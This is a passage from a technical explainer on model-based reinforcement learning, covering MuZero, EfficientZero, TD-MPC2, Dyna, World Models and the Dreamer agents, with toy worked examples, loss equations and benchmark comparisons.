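The three terms measure the errors in the policy, the value and the reward, and the reward term starts at k = 1. The policy target π is the search's distribution over actions at that step, and the reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target z is the final result in board games, while in Atari MuZero uses a ten-step return that bootstraps from the search's value estimate.

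If the stored episode is "wait, take", h first encodes S. After "wait", g should predict a reward of 0, and f should give the new hidden state a value of 3. After "take", g should predict a reward of 3. The loss adjusts all three functions together, so an error in predicting the last reward can change how h encodes S.

In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero, even though it wasn't given the rules and used a smaller network. In Atari, it beat R2D2, the best model-free agent at the time, in 42 of 57 games.

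Schrittwieser and colleagues also built *MuZero Reanalyze*, a version for smaller amounts of data. As its network improves, the agent searches again from old observations to replace outdated search results. These fresh searches provide the policy target in 80% of updates, and the agent trains on each state 20 times as often as the standard version does. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of what standard MuZero used, its median score was 731% of the human score. LASER, the best model-free agent in the comparison, reached 431% with the same number of frames. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) later used the same idea to learn from a fixed dataset.

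### Why search gives a richer update

A search evaluates many actions, including ones the agent never took, and its result is a training target for the policy's whole distribution over actions. An actor-critic update instead raises or lowers the probability of the action the agent took.

One way to turn search values into a target is to multiply each action's old probability by an exponential of its value, then scale the results to add up to 1:

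$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

In S, two steps of lookahead give 2.7 for waiting and 1 for taking. If the policy starts with both actions equally likely and λ = 1, the new probability of waiting is e^2.7 / (e^2.7 + e^1), or about 85%.

The formula gives exactly the policy that maximises the average Q minus λ times the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of distance between the new policy and the old one. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's visit counts approximately solve the same problem with the two policies swapped in the KL divergence. That version puts waiting at 79% instead of 85%. The λ implied by AlphaZero's search shrinks as simulations accumulate. After 50 simulations it is about 0.17 in this example, which would put waiting at 95%. Tree search therefore belongs to the same family as TRPO, which also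 optimises for higher value while limiting the change from the old policy.

With a step size of 1, training towards the search's target of 85% moves x, the number that sets the chance of waiting in S, by 0.35. The actor-critic update with a perfect critic moved it by only 0.0875. All of the difference comes from looking further ahead. If the search used the coin-tosser's value of 1.35 for waiting, the target would be 59% and x would move by 0.087, almost the same as in the actor-critic update.

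With only two actions, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other, so training on a full distribution over actions adds nothing. It should help much more in chess, where AlphaZero's network has 4,672 outputs for possible moves and a policy gradient gives direct feedback on only the move played.

There is some direct evidence that search provides a stronger training signal. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero's network on Ms. Pac-Man by Q-learning, without search, it improved more slowly and ended at a much lower score. But *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari results without deep search, so deep search may not be the only way to get this benefit.

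Visit counts make poor targets when simulations are few. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* bounds how far they can be from the exact solution when that solution stays fixed: (A − 1)/(A + N), for A actions and N simulations. With Atari's 18 actions and 50 simulations, a probability could be off by as much as 25 percentage points. An action the search never visits also gets no credit, however good it is. Using the exact solution instead of the counts improved results, especially with few simulations.

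*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* offers another remedy. The search samples a set of different actions from the policy by adding random noise to their log-probabilities and keeping the actions with the highest totals. It divides its simulations among these candidates and gradually narrows them down to the best. The best of a sample is at least as good as the sample's average, so on average the choice is no worse than the policy if the values are right. The method works with very few simulations. Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation that tree search needs, as in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), which draws on the regularised-policy result.

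### A model that predicts only what matters

SimPLe, the 2019 agent that learned inside a simulated game, had to predict whole frames, including scenery that doesn't affect the score. But MuZero is not trained to match its hidden states to frames. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out when a model like MuZero's is good enough for planning.

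Their definition uses the *Bellman update*, which computes a state's value from the reward and the value of the next state, averaged over what the policy might do and what might follow:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

A model is *value equivalent* to the real environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if the model and the environment produce the same Bellman updates for all of them.

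Suppose M is equally likely to be red or blue, and the rewards are the same either way. A model that always predicts red is wrong about the colour half the time, but it gives the right update for any value function that ignores colour. An agent using such a value function can therefore still plan with the model.

However, how well a value-equivalent model supports planning depends heavily on which policies and value functions it is matched to. Suppose that, in a false model, waiting in S gives a reward of 1.35 and ends the episode. This model is exactly value equivalent for the coin-tosser's value function, where V(M) is 1.5. For an agent that always chooses "take" in M, the true value of waiting is 2.7, but the model still gives 1.35, so an agent planning with it would never discover the better plan. Similarly, *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues) found that MuZero's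 models are least accurate for actions its policy rarely takes.

Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. Value equivalence therefore helps only when the model has to work for a limited set of policies and value functions, and it helps most when the model is too small to capture everything. They also showed that training such a small model to predict the next state as accurately as possible can miss a value-equivalent model of the same size.

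*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extended the theory of value equivalence and, according to He and colleagues, linked it to MuZero by showing that a simplified form of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the model's value-equivalence error. Reducing that loss to zero would make the model value equivalent, but in real training the loss does not reach zero.

### EfficientZero: learning from two hours of play

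When data are scarce, rewards, values and policies don't provide enough information to learn a model. On Atari 100k, MuZero's median score was 23% of the human score, well below the median for SPR, a model-free agent. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* attributed this to three problems and changed MuZero to address each one.

In many games most rewards are zero and early value estimates are mostly noise, so the dynamics function g has little to learn from. EfficientZero adds a *consistency loss*, which trains g to predict the hidden state that h produces from the real next observation. A hidden state has at least several hundred numbers, so each step gives g far more information than a single reward would. This moves away from pure value equivalence, because the model must now predict the next state's encoding whether or not it affects the value, though it still doesn't have to reconstruct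 the frame's pixels.

The exact timing of a reward is also hard to predict. In Pong, a player who stands still will clearly miss the ball, but the frame in which the point is lost is hard to guess, and errors in predicting single rewards add up along a branch of the tree. The search needs only the sum of the rewards, so EfficientZero predicts the *value prefix*, the total reward over the imagined steps so far.

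The remaining problem is stale data, because a ten-step return from an old episode includes rewards earned by a worse policy. EfficientZero adjusts how many of these rewards it uses and estimates the rest of the return with a new search that uses the current network.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) went further and estimated the value of most old states entirely inside the model, by averaging the returns of the search's simulations. It uses ordinary multi-step returns for recent data, and for all data early in training, when the model is still poor. It also uses the Gumbel search.

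Wang and colleagues give these human-normalised scores on Atari 100k:

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| DreamerV3 | 112.0% | 49.0% |
| BBF (model-free) | 224.7% | 91.7% |
| EfficientZero | 194.5% | 109.0% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 242.8% | 128.6% |

The abstract of EfficientZero's own paper gives the same median, 109.0%.

EfficientZero's improvement over MuZero is by far the largest in this line of work, and it came with almost no change to the search. V2's gain is smaller than it looks from the means. By my calculation from the individual scores, two games, Demon Attack and Asterix, account for over three-quarters of the rise in the mean. V2 beats the human in 15 of the 26 games, compared with 14 for EfficientZero, and it scores zero in Freeway, where EfficientZero scored 21.8. V2's higher median is better evidence of a general improvement than its higher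 mean.

### Continuous control and TD-MPC2

A robot's joint can turn by any amount, so a search cannot list all its possible actions. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) adapted MuZero to search over a small sample of actions instead. EfficientZero V2 also samples actions, drawing some from the policy and some from a version of it that spreads probability more evenly, so that the search considers actions the policy would rarely try.

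*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) optimises a whole sequence of actions at once instead of using tree search. Like MuZero, it learns an encoder, a dynamics function, a reward predictor, a critic and a policy, and it never reconstructs its observations. Its loss adds up the errors in the predicted next hidden state, reward and value, and the hidden-state error is a consistency term like EfficientZero's.

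To choose an action, TD-MPC2 looks for the sequence of H actions with the highest

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h,a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H,a_H)$$

where z is the hidden state, R the predicted reward and Q the critic. It proceeds as follows:

1. The planner draws many action sequences from a bell curve for each action at each time step, and adds some that the policy suggests.
2. The model predicts the return of every sequence.
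3. The planner moves the centre and width of the bell curves towards the sequences with the highest returns, then samples again.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent carries out only the first action. At the next step it plans again, starting from the previous plan shifted by one step.

In *model predictive control*, an agent plans a few steps, carries out the first and then plans again. The critic makes up for the short horizon by estimating the rewards beyond it. In the toy environment, an agent planning one step ahead without a critic would compare a reward of 1 for taking with 0 for waiting, and wrongly take. With the coin-tosser's critic, waiting is worth 1.35, so the agent correctly waits.

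MuZero trains its policy to imitate the search, whereas TD-MPC2 trains its policy much as SAC does, to favor actions the critic rates highly while keeping some randomness. Planning improves the actions the agent takes, and therefore the experience it collects, but TD-MPC2 never trains the policy to match the planner's result.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and moving a model of human muscles. With the same settings for every task, it learned from less data than SAC and DreamerV3 and reached higher final scores. They also trained a single agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks. TD-MPC2 improved with size, whereas the original TD-MPC had often become worse, largely because changes in the new version made training more stable. One of these changes rescales the hidden state so that its values cannot grow without limit.

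The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness, reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

Wang and colleagues compared TD-MPC2 with EfficientZero V2 on 20 simulated control tasks, using 50,000 to 100,000 steps of data and readings from the body's own sensors. TD-MPC2 averaged 741 points and EfficientZero V2 723, which is close to a tie with three runs per task. SAC, which does not plan, averaged 552. TD-MPC2 used much more computation to plan than EfficientZero V2, predicting 9,216 hidden states for each decision rather than 32.

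On 20 tasks where the agent sees only camera images, V2 averaged 726 against DreamerV3's 499. Its lead over other agents narrowed when all the agents had more data, so its advantage is mainly sample efficiency.

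## How does an agent learn from imagined experience?

MuZero and TD-MPC2 plan every time they act. An agent can instead use its model during training to generate *imagined experience*, meaning sequences of states, actions and rewards that never took place. It updates its policy on these sequences much as it would on real experience, and after training it needs only the policy to act. Murphy calls this *background planning*.

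### Dyna

Richard Sutton proposed the basic loop at the start of the 1990s under the name Dyna. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It takes an action in the real environment.
2. It updates its policy or value estimates from the result, as a model-free agent would.
3. It updates its model from the same result.
4. It generates some imagined steps with the model and learns from those too.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) builds on the idea and cites Dyna as an early way to combine model-based and model-free learning.

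In the toy environment, a one-step critic whose values start at zero raises only V(M) after its first "wait, take". A Dyna agent can then immediately imagine waiting in S and arriving in M. Because V(M) is now positive, the agent can raise V(S) without playing again.

A replay buffer would do equally well here, because the model contains no information beyond the one stored episode. Once the model can generalise, it has an advantage because it can continue from a stored situation with the actions the current policy would select, while a buffer can only repeat what older policies did.

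### World Models (2018)

A table is enough to model S and M, but not a video game. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a model of games from images out of two neural networks, and added a very small controller to choose the actions. They trained the parts one after another:

1. An agent plays at random and records its frames and actions.
2. The first network learns to compress each frame into a short list of numbers, z, from which a decoder can rebuild the frame.
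3. The second network has a memory, h, and learns to predict the next z from the current z, the action and h. It outputs a probability distribution, since more than one thing may happen next.
4. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES tries many controllers, which choose actions from z and h, and gradually shifts its search towards the ones that score best.

They first tried this on a car-racing game. Solving it requires an average of at least 900 points over 100 consecutive trials, which allows very few driving mistakes. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version, reports that their agent was the first known to solve it. In this experiment, the world model only supplied z and h and received no reward signal.

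In the second experiment, the controller trained entirely inside a model of VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. It then worked in the real game without further training, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The survey calls this the first work to make such training succeed at scale from pixels, though the idea of pairing a controller with a model dates to a 1990 paper by Schmidhuber. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the Doom experiment under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game", because a controller can also learn to exploit a model's errors.

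Oh (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that the first network encodes each frame without any memory of earlier ones and, because training happens in separate stages, cannot adapt its encoding to the task. Random play also limits the design, because a model trained on it learns little about parts of a game that random play rarely reaches.

### Dreamer's recurrent state-space model

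The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, train all their parts together and keep collecting new experience as the policy improves. The third version, DreamerV3, is the best documented. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes it and appeared in *Nature* two years after the preprint.

DreamerV3's world model is a *recurrent state-space model*, or RSSM. Its core has three parts:

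$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The memory h summarises everything up to the last action. The encoder q turns the new observation x into a description, z. The predictor p predicts z from h alone. Further networks use h and z together to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation.

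During real play the agent gets z from the encoder. In imagination there is no observation, so the model draws z from the predictor.

Suppose again that state M is equally likely to be red or blue. After "wait", the memory records that the agent is about to enter M, but not which colour M will be. The predictor should give each colour a probability of one half, and each imagined visit to M samples one of them. A model that can output only a single best guess might produce a blurred average of the two colours.

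Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

The *prediction loss* measures errors in the reconstructed observation, the reward and the continuation signal. The *dynamics loss* is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the predictor's, and it trains the predictor to match the encoder. The *representation loss* is the same KL divergence, but it trains the encoder to make z easier to predict.

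The representation loss could lead the encoder to discard information, because a z that contains none is the easiest to predict. The loss's low weight of 0.1 reduces this risk, as does a rule called *free bits*, which switches off both KL losses whenever they fall below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits. In the example, the encoder gives one colour a probability of 1 and the predictor gives each of the two colours 1/2. The KL divergence is therefore ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is below the threshold, so neither loss trains the encoder to discard the colour.

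### Sixteen imagined steps

To train the policy, DreamerV3 takes a stretch of real experience from its replay buffer, encodes it, and lets the actor continue from there inside the world model. Each imagined trajectory has 16 steps. In Hafner and colleagues' Atari example, the agent trains on each real step about 32 times. If every replayed step starts a trajectory, the agent gets roughly 500 imagined steps for each real one.

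Sixteen steps is a short horizon for an agent with a discount of 0.997. If the reward were the same at every step, the first 16 would contribute only about 5% of the return. The critic has to estimate the rest, and it learns from the λ-return:

$$R_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right)$$

Here v is the critic's estimate and c is the continuation signal, which is 0 when the episode ends. At the last imagined step, the critic's estimate replaces the return.

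Take the imagined trajectory "wait, take", with λ = 0.95, a discount of 0.9 and the coin-tosser's values V(S) = 1.175 and V(M) = 1.5. "Take" in M gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode, so the return at M is 3. The return at S is

$$0 + 0.9 \times (0.05 \times 1.5 + 0.95 \times 3) = 2.63$$

and subtracting V(S) gives an advantage of about 1.46.

This is far above waiting's true advantage of 0.175, because the imagined agent happened to choose well in M. If it imagines "wait, wait" instead, the return at S is 0.07 and the advantage is −1.11. The two advantages average to exactly 0.175. A model-free agent would have to play more episodes to average out such noise, whereas DreamerV3 can imagine more trajectories. But the imagined agent can find the reward of 3 only if the model has learned about it, which normally requires the real agent to have tried "take" in M.

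The actor then maximises

$$\sum_t \left[\frac{R_t^{\lambda} - v_t}{\max(1, S)}\,\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, H[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)]\right]$$

treating the fraction as a constant. H is the policy's entropy and η is 0.0003. Apart from the scaling by S, this is REINFORCE with a critic and an entropy bonus, much as in A3C, applied to imagined data.

S is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. In the toy environment the returns run from 0 to 3, so S is about 3, and dividing by it turns an advantage of 1.46 into 0.49. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 would leave the scaled advantage at 0.49, so the same entropy bonus would still be suitable. Returns that span less than 1 stay as they are, because scaling them up when rewards are rare would mostly amplify noise.

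The critic also trains on real sequences from the buffer, with a weight of 0.3, which helps where the model has trouble predicting rewards.

In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples each action from its actor without looking ahead. Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, used the same kind of world model to search over action sequences before each action. Because Dreamer does not search, its updates are also less informative than MuZero's, and it relies on a large number of imagined trajectories to compensate.

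### From the first Dreamer to the third

The first Dreamer trained its actor differently, by calculating how a small change in an action would change the predicted rewards and adjusting the actor to increase them. The algorithm can work backwards through the imagined sequence to calculate this because the world model is a neural network, whereas it cannot do the same through a real environment.

*Introducing Dreamer* (Hafner, 2020) reports that Dreamer averaged a score of 823 on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images, while D4PG, the best model-free agent on that benchmark, averaged 786. Dreamer learned from 5 million frames in 16 hours, compared with 100 million frames in 24 hours for D4PG.

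DreamerV2 extended the approach to Atari. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that DreamerV2's z consists of discrete categories, whereas the first version used continuous numbers. DreamerV3 uses REINFORCE for both discrete and continuous actions and no longer backpropagates gradients through the model to train the policy.

### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 in eight domains without changing its settings, apart from the model size and the number of updates per step, which they chose to suit the computing budget. The results outside Minecraft were:

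| Benchmark | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | 57 games | above MuZero and Rainbow |
| ProcGen, randomly generated levels | 16 games | above PPG and Rainbow |
| DMLab, 3D mazes and memory tasks | 30 | above IMPALA and R2D2+, which had ten times the data |
| Atari 100k | 26 games | above SimPLe and SPR, below EfficientZero |
| Robot control from body sensors | 20 | level with TD-MPC2 |
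| Robot control from images | 20 | above TD-MPC2 |
| BSuite, small diagnostic tests | 23 | above Boot DQN |

This comparison with TD-MPC2 conflicts with an earlier one, in which Hansen's team found TD-MPC2 ahead. The two teams used different sets of tasks, so both results may be right, but neither shows that one agent is better in general.

PPO is a more informative baseline because it can also be applied to nearly any task. Hafner and colleagues tuned a single PPO configuration to perform as well as possible across all domains and checked that it matched the best published PPO scores on ProcGen. DreamerV3 outperformed this baseline in every domain.

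However, both agents received the same amount of experience in this comparison, not the same amount of computation. PPO ran about ten times faster than DreamerV3 in the Atari setting because it reuses its data much less. The result is strong evidence that DreamerV3 is more sample-efficient and is robust to new tasks, but weaker evidence that it makes better use of a fixed amount of computation when a fast simulator is available.

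### Diamonds in Minecraft

A Minecraft player starts in a randomly generated world made of blocks. To get a diamond, the player has to cut wood, make a series of better tools, and dig deep underground, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 the first time it reached each of 12 milestones along the way in an episode, plus tiny rewards for changes in health.

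DreamerV3 learned from scratch, without human demonstrations or a sequence of easier lessons. All ten training runs found diamonds in Minecraft within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, and each run took nine days on one graphics processor. No earlier algorithm had found diamonds from scratch. PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA never found one in the same environment, though several of the baselines made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed to mine diamonds.

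The environment was easier than the normal game in two ways. Breaking a block normally means holding down the mouse button for hundreds of steps. An untrained agent that picks among 25 actions at random has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of doing that for 400 steps in a row, so Hafner and colleagues made blocks break within a few steps. The agent could also craft a tool with a single action instead of moving items around a grid with the mouse.

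These changes don't explain why DreamerV3 beat the other algorithms, which also benefited from them. They do rule out a direct comparison with OpenAI's VPT, which had found diamonds earlier at normal breaking speed and with mouse-driven crafting, using human data and 720 graphics processors for nine days. DreamerV3 found diamonds in every run, but not in every episode. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally, and suggests that its memory may be too short.

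### Is DreamerV3 an incremental improvement?

Its structure is nearly the same as DreamerV2's. Most of the new parts are what Hafner and colleagues call robustness techniques, which keep training stable when tasks differ in the size of their rewards or the complexity of their images. Four of them matter most:

- *Symlog* compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1). A value of 1,000 becomes 6.9 and −1,000 becomes −6.9, while 0.1 stays at roughly 0.1.
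- *Free bits with KL balancing* is the combination of the 1-nat threshold and the unequal weights on the two KL losses.
- *Return normalisation* is the division by S in the actor's objective.
- *Two-hot regression* turns the prediction of a number into a choice among fixed bins. If the nearest bins were at 2 and 4, a return of 2.63 would become a target of 68% on the first and 32% on the second. The size of the update then no longer depends on the size of the return. The real bins are exponentially spaced, so they cover both tiny and enormous values.

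DreamerV3 also has a different network architecture, a different optimiser and a larger replay buffer, so these four techniques do not account for the whole difference from V2.

Hafner and colleagues removed the techniques one at a time on 14 varied tasks. Free bits with KL balancing contributed most on average, followed by return normalisation and two-hot regression. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made no difference on others, which is what one would expect of changes whose purpose is generality. (Removing the training signal from image reconstruction hurt more than removing the signal from rewards and values.)

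The academic group vitalab described DreamerV3 in a 2023 review as DreamerV2 plus a "bag of tricks". In a LessWrong discussion, *Linkpost DreamerV3 a general RL architecture* (2023), one reader pointed out that agents with an actor, a critic and a world model had existed for years. The original poster was impressed by the result but suspected that it came from enormous engineering effort. The poster wondered whether the team had tried every discount value from 0.995 to 0.999 before choosing exactly 0.997.

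It is reasonable to suspect hidden tuning, but that cannot explain the agent's success in Minecraft. Training there takes too long for extensive tuning, and Hafner and colleagues used the default settings.

To test whether the techniques also help other algorithms, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues added five of them to PPO in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), using more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. On 35 control tasks, where rewards already have a convenient size, PPO got slightly worse. On Atari with *reward clipping*, which is standard and limits each reward to between -1 and 1, it did about the same as before. Without clipping, the techniques recovered most of the performance that plain PPO lost. Symlog helped most by far, while two-hot regression tended to hurt performance.

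The experiment suggests that the techniques solve the specific problem of widely varying reward sizes and help little where a simpler fix already exists. It could not test free bits with KL balancing, the most important technique in Dreamer's own ablation, because PPO has no world model to apply it to. DreamerV3 is therefore an incremental improvement on DreamerV2, with gains that depend on the world-model design it inherited, but it is a different kind of agent from PPO.

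### Larger models

Reinforcement learning agents often fail to improve when their networks grow, as happened with the widened BBF. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 at six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on a DMLab task and on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Larger models reached higher scores and needed less interaction to do so. More updates per real step further reduced the amount of interaction needed.

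Someone with more computing power can therefore expect a better agent without retuning its settings. But the evidence comes from two tasks, and a larger model needs more computation for each update, so needing less interaction doesn't necessarily reduce total computation.

### Dreamer 4: learning without the environment

DreamerV3 still follows Dyna's loop, in which the agent acts in the real environment, improves its world model and trains inside it. A half-trained policy is harmless in a video game but could break a real robot. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), trains without interacting with the real environment. It learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

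The recordings show people building houses and exploring as well as mining, and their resolution is much higher than that of DreamerV3's 64 × 64 images. Hafner told the podcast TalkRL that the RSSM could not handle such varied data. Dreamer 4 replaces it with two *transformers*, the type of network used in language models. The first, with 400 million parameters, compresses video frames. The second, with 1.6 billion, predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's actions.

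The second network is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible frame remains. Such models can represent many possible futures, but they are slow. A standard version needed 64 steps per frame and produced 0.8 frames per second on one graphics processor, while Minecraft runs at 20.

Dreamer 4 speeds this up with *shortcut forcing*. The network receives the step size as an input and learns to make one large step end where two smaller ones would have. Four steps per frame are then enough. The network also predicts the clean frame directly, which reduces the small errors that would otherwise build up over a long video. With further changes to the architecture, the final model runs at 21 frames per second.

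Training has three phases:

1. The two transformers learn to compress and predict the recorded video.
2. The agent learns to imitate the human players on 20 separate tasks, such as "mine iron ore", and to predict the reward for each task.
3. The actor and critic train on imagined trajectories, while the transformers stay fixed.

The critic still learns from λ-returns. The actor uses a newer objective, PMPO, which uses only the sign of each advantage, so +1.46 counts the same as +0.01. PMPO therefore needs no normalisation, and tasks with large rewards cannot dominate the others. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit errors in the world model.

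Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game, at normal block-breaking speed and with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, trained by imitation only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
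| Imitation, starting from Google's Gemma 3 model | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded data. It did so in only seven of 1,000 episodes, so its results for the iron pickaxe are better evidence of how much training in imagination helps. This training raised the success rate for obtaining an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time needed from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. It made almost no difference for easy items such as logs, which the imitation policy already obtained nearly every time.

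Much of Dreamer 4's apparent saving in data over VPT has nothing to do with imagination. VPT learned from 270,000 hours of web video, about a hundred times as much as Dreamer 4, but an agent trained from scratch by imitation on the small dataset also beat it easily. Part of the saving comes from dividing the problem into tasks. During the test, the agent followed a fixed list of tasks written by the researchers, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. Without task instructions, the imitation agent trained from scratch obtained the stone pickaxe in 8.8% of episodes, compared with 53.8% with them.

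To test Dreamer 4's world model itself, a person tried to complete 16 tasks while playing inside it. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model of Minecraft. But Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play as context, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

The model also needs few recordings that include the player's key presses and mouse movements. Trained on all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions, it achieved 85% of the improvement that the full set of actions brings on a standard measure of image accuracy. This matters for robots because the web has plenty of video, but almost none of it comes with a record of motor commands.

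Dreamer 4 needs much more computation than its predecessor, DreamerV3. The team trained it on 256 to 1,024 specialised chips. Hafner said on TalkRL that its world model is about 40 times slower than DreamerV3's, and that DreamerV3 remains a sensible choice for simpler tasks. He also described experiments, left out of the paper, in which the agent played the real game for a few rounds and the model learned from the recordings. This improved the results and allowed a much weaker KL penalty, so a little real experience is still useful where it is safe to collect.

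In July 2026, a team outside DeepMind, backed by the company Reactor, released OpenDreamer, an open reproduction of Dreamer 4's world model with full training code, according to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026). Hafner has left DeepMind and now runs Embo, which develops AI for general-purpose robots.

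## Does a world model help through planning, extra data or better representations?

DreamerV3 outscored PPO, and TD-MPC2 outscored SAC, but neither result shows which use of the world model made the difference. The most obvious explanation is lookahead, because a model lets an agent compare actions before it acts or updates its policy. The model also generates imagined experience, which gives the policy more data to train on. The least obvious benefit is a better *representation*, the internal features the agent's network computes from each observation. Training a network to predict what comes next changes those features, and a policy and critic that use them may learn faster even if the agent never plans or imagines anything.

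Suppose all value estimates in the toy environment start at zero and the agent plays "wait, wait". Every reward is zero, so every TD error is zero and the critic learns nothing. A network that is also trained to predict the next state still learns that waiting in S leads to M, and that M is different from S. When the agent first receives the reward of 3, the critic already has features that separate the two states.

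Researchers can separate these effects by removing one and keeping the rest. To test lookahead, they can keep the model but have the agent act directly from its policy. To test imagined experience, they can replace it with real steps from a replay buffer. To test representation, they can keep the prediction loss without any planning or imagined experience, or stop that loss from changing the features.

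### Removing search from MuZero

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) ran the lookahead test on MuZero, which uses tree search to provide the policy's training targets, to pick actions during training and to pick actions at test time. They switched on these uses separately in eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, a toy version of Ms. Pac-Man with many mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, and three simulated control tasks.

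The table gives median scores on a scale where 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is full MuZero.

| Variant | Search sets policy targets | Search acts in training | Search acts at test time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | no | no | no | 46.7% |
| Learn | yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| Data | no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

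More than four-fifths of the gap between One-Step and full MuZero comes from search during training. Part of that contribution comes from the richer update described earlier, and the rest comes from better actions, which lead the agent to more useful real states. Search at test time added little in most tasks, though it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-jointed pendulum.

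Searching just two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, and deep search trees made the agent worse in the toy Ms. Pac-Man. More simulations helped up to a point, but too many hurt performance in several tasks.

Errors in the learned model seem to explain little of this. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents search with the real simulator instead, the median score rose by only about two percentage points. When they replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, performance collapsed even with the simulator. This is probably because the critic had learned about actions the policy usually takes, and its estimates for other actions were poor. MuZero's own search mostly avoids those other actions because the policy guides it.

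In mazes unlike the ones they had trained on, searching with a perfect simulator helped the agents somewhat, but they still scored far below what direct training on those mazes would give.

These experiments don't isolate planning completely. One-Step still uses the model to look one step ahead. Hamrick and colleagues attribute some of the improvement over One-Step to training a model over several steps, which may also improve the features. They also compared agents after a large, fixed amount of training, so the percentages are weak evidence about sample efficiency.

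### Imagined steps or replayed ones?

A replay buffer also lets an agent learn more without further play. van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, asked what a learned model adds to it. If a model reproduces every stored transition perfectly, and the agent uses it only to imagine one step from states it has visited, with the actions it took there, the updates are identical to those from replay. A less accurate model used in the same way should probably do no better, and running it takes more computation than replay.

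Training on model-generated data can also work worse than training on replayed data. When a replay buffer holds whole episodes, most states the agent enters are also states it leaves, so the critic trains on them directly. A model can predict a transition from a stored state to one that the buffer rarely contains. The critic's estimate for that state then changes only as a side effect of other updates, which is how the deadly triad causes estimates to grow without limit.

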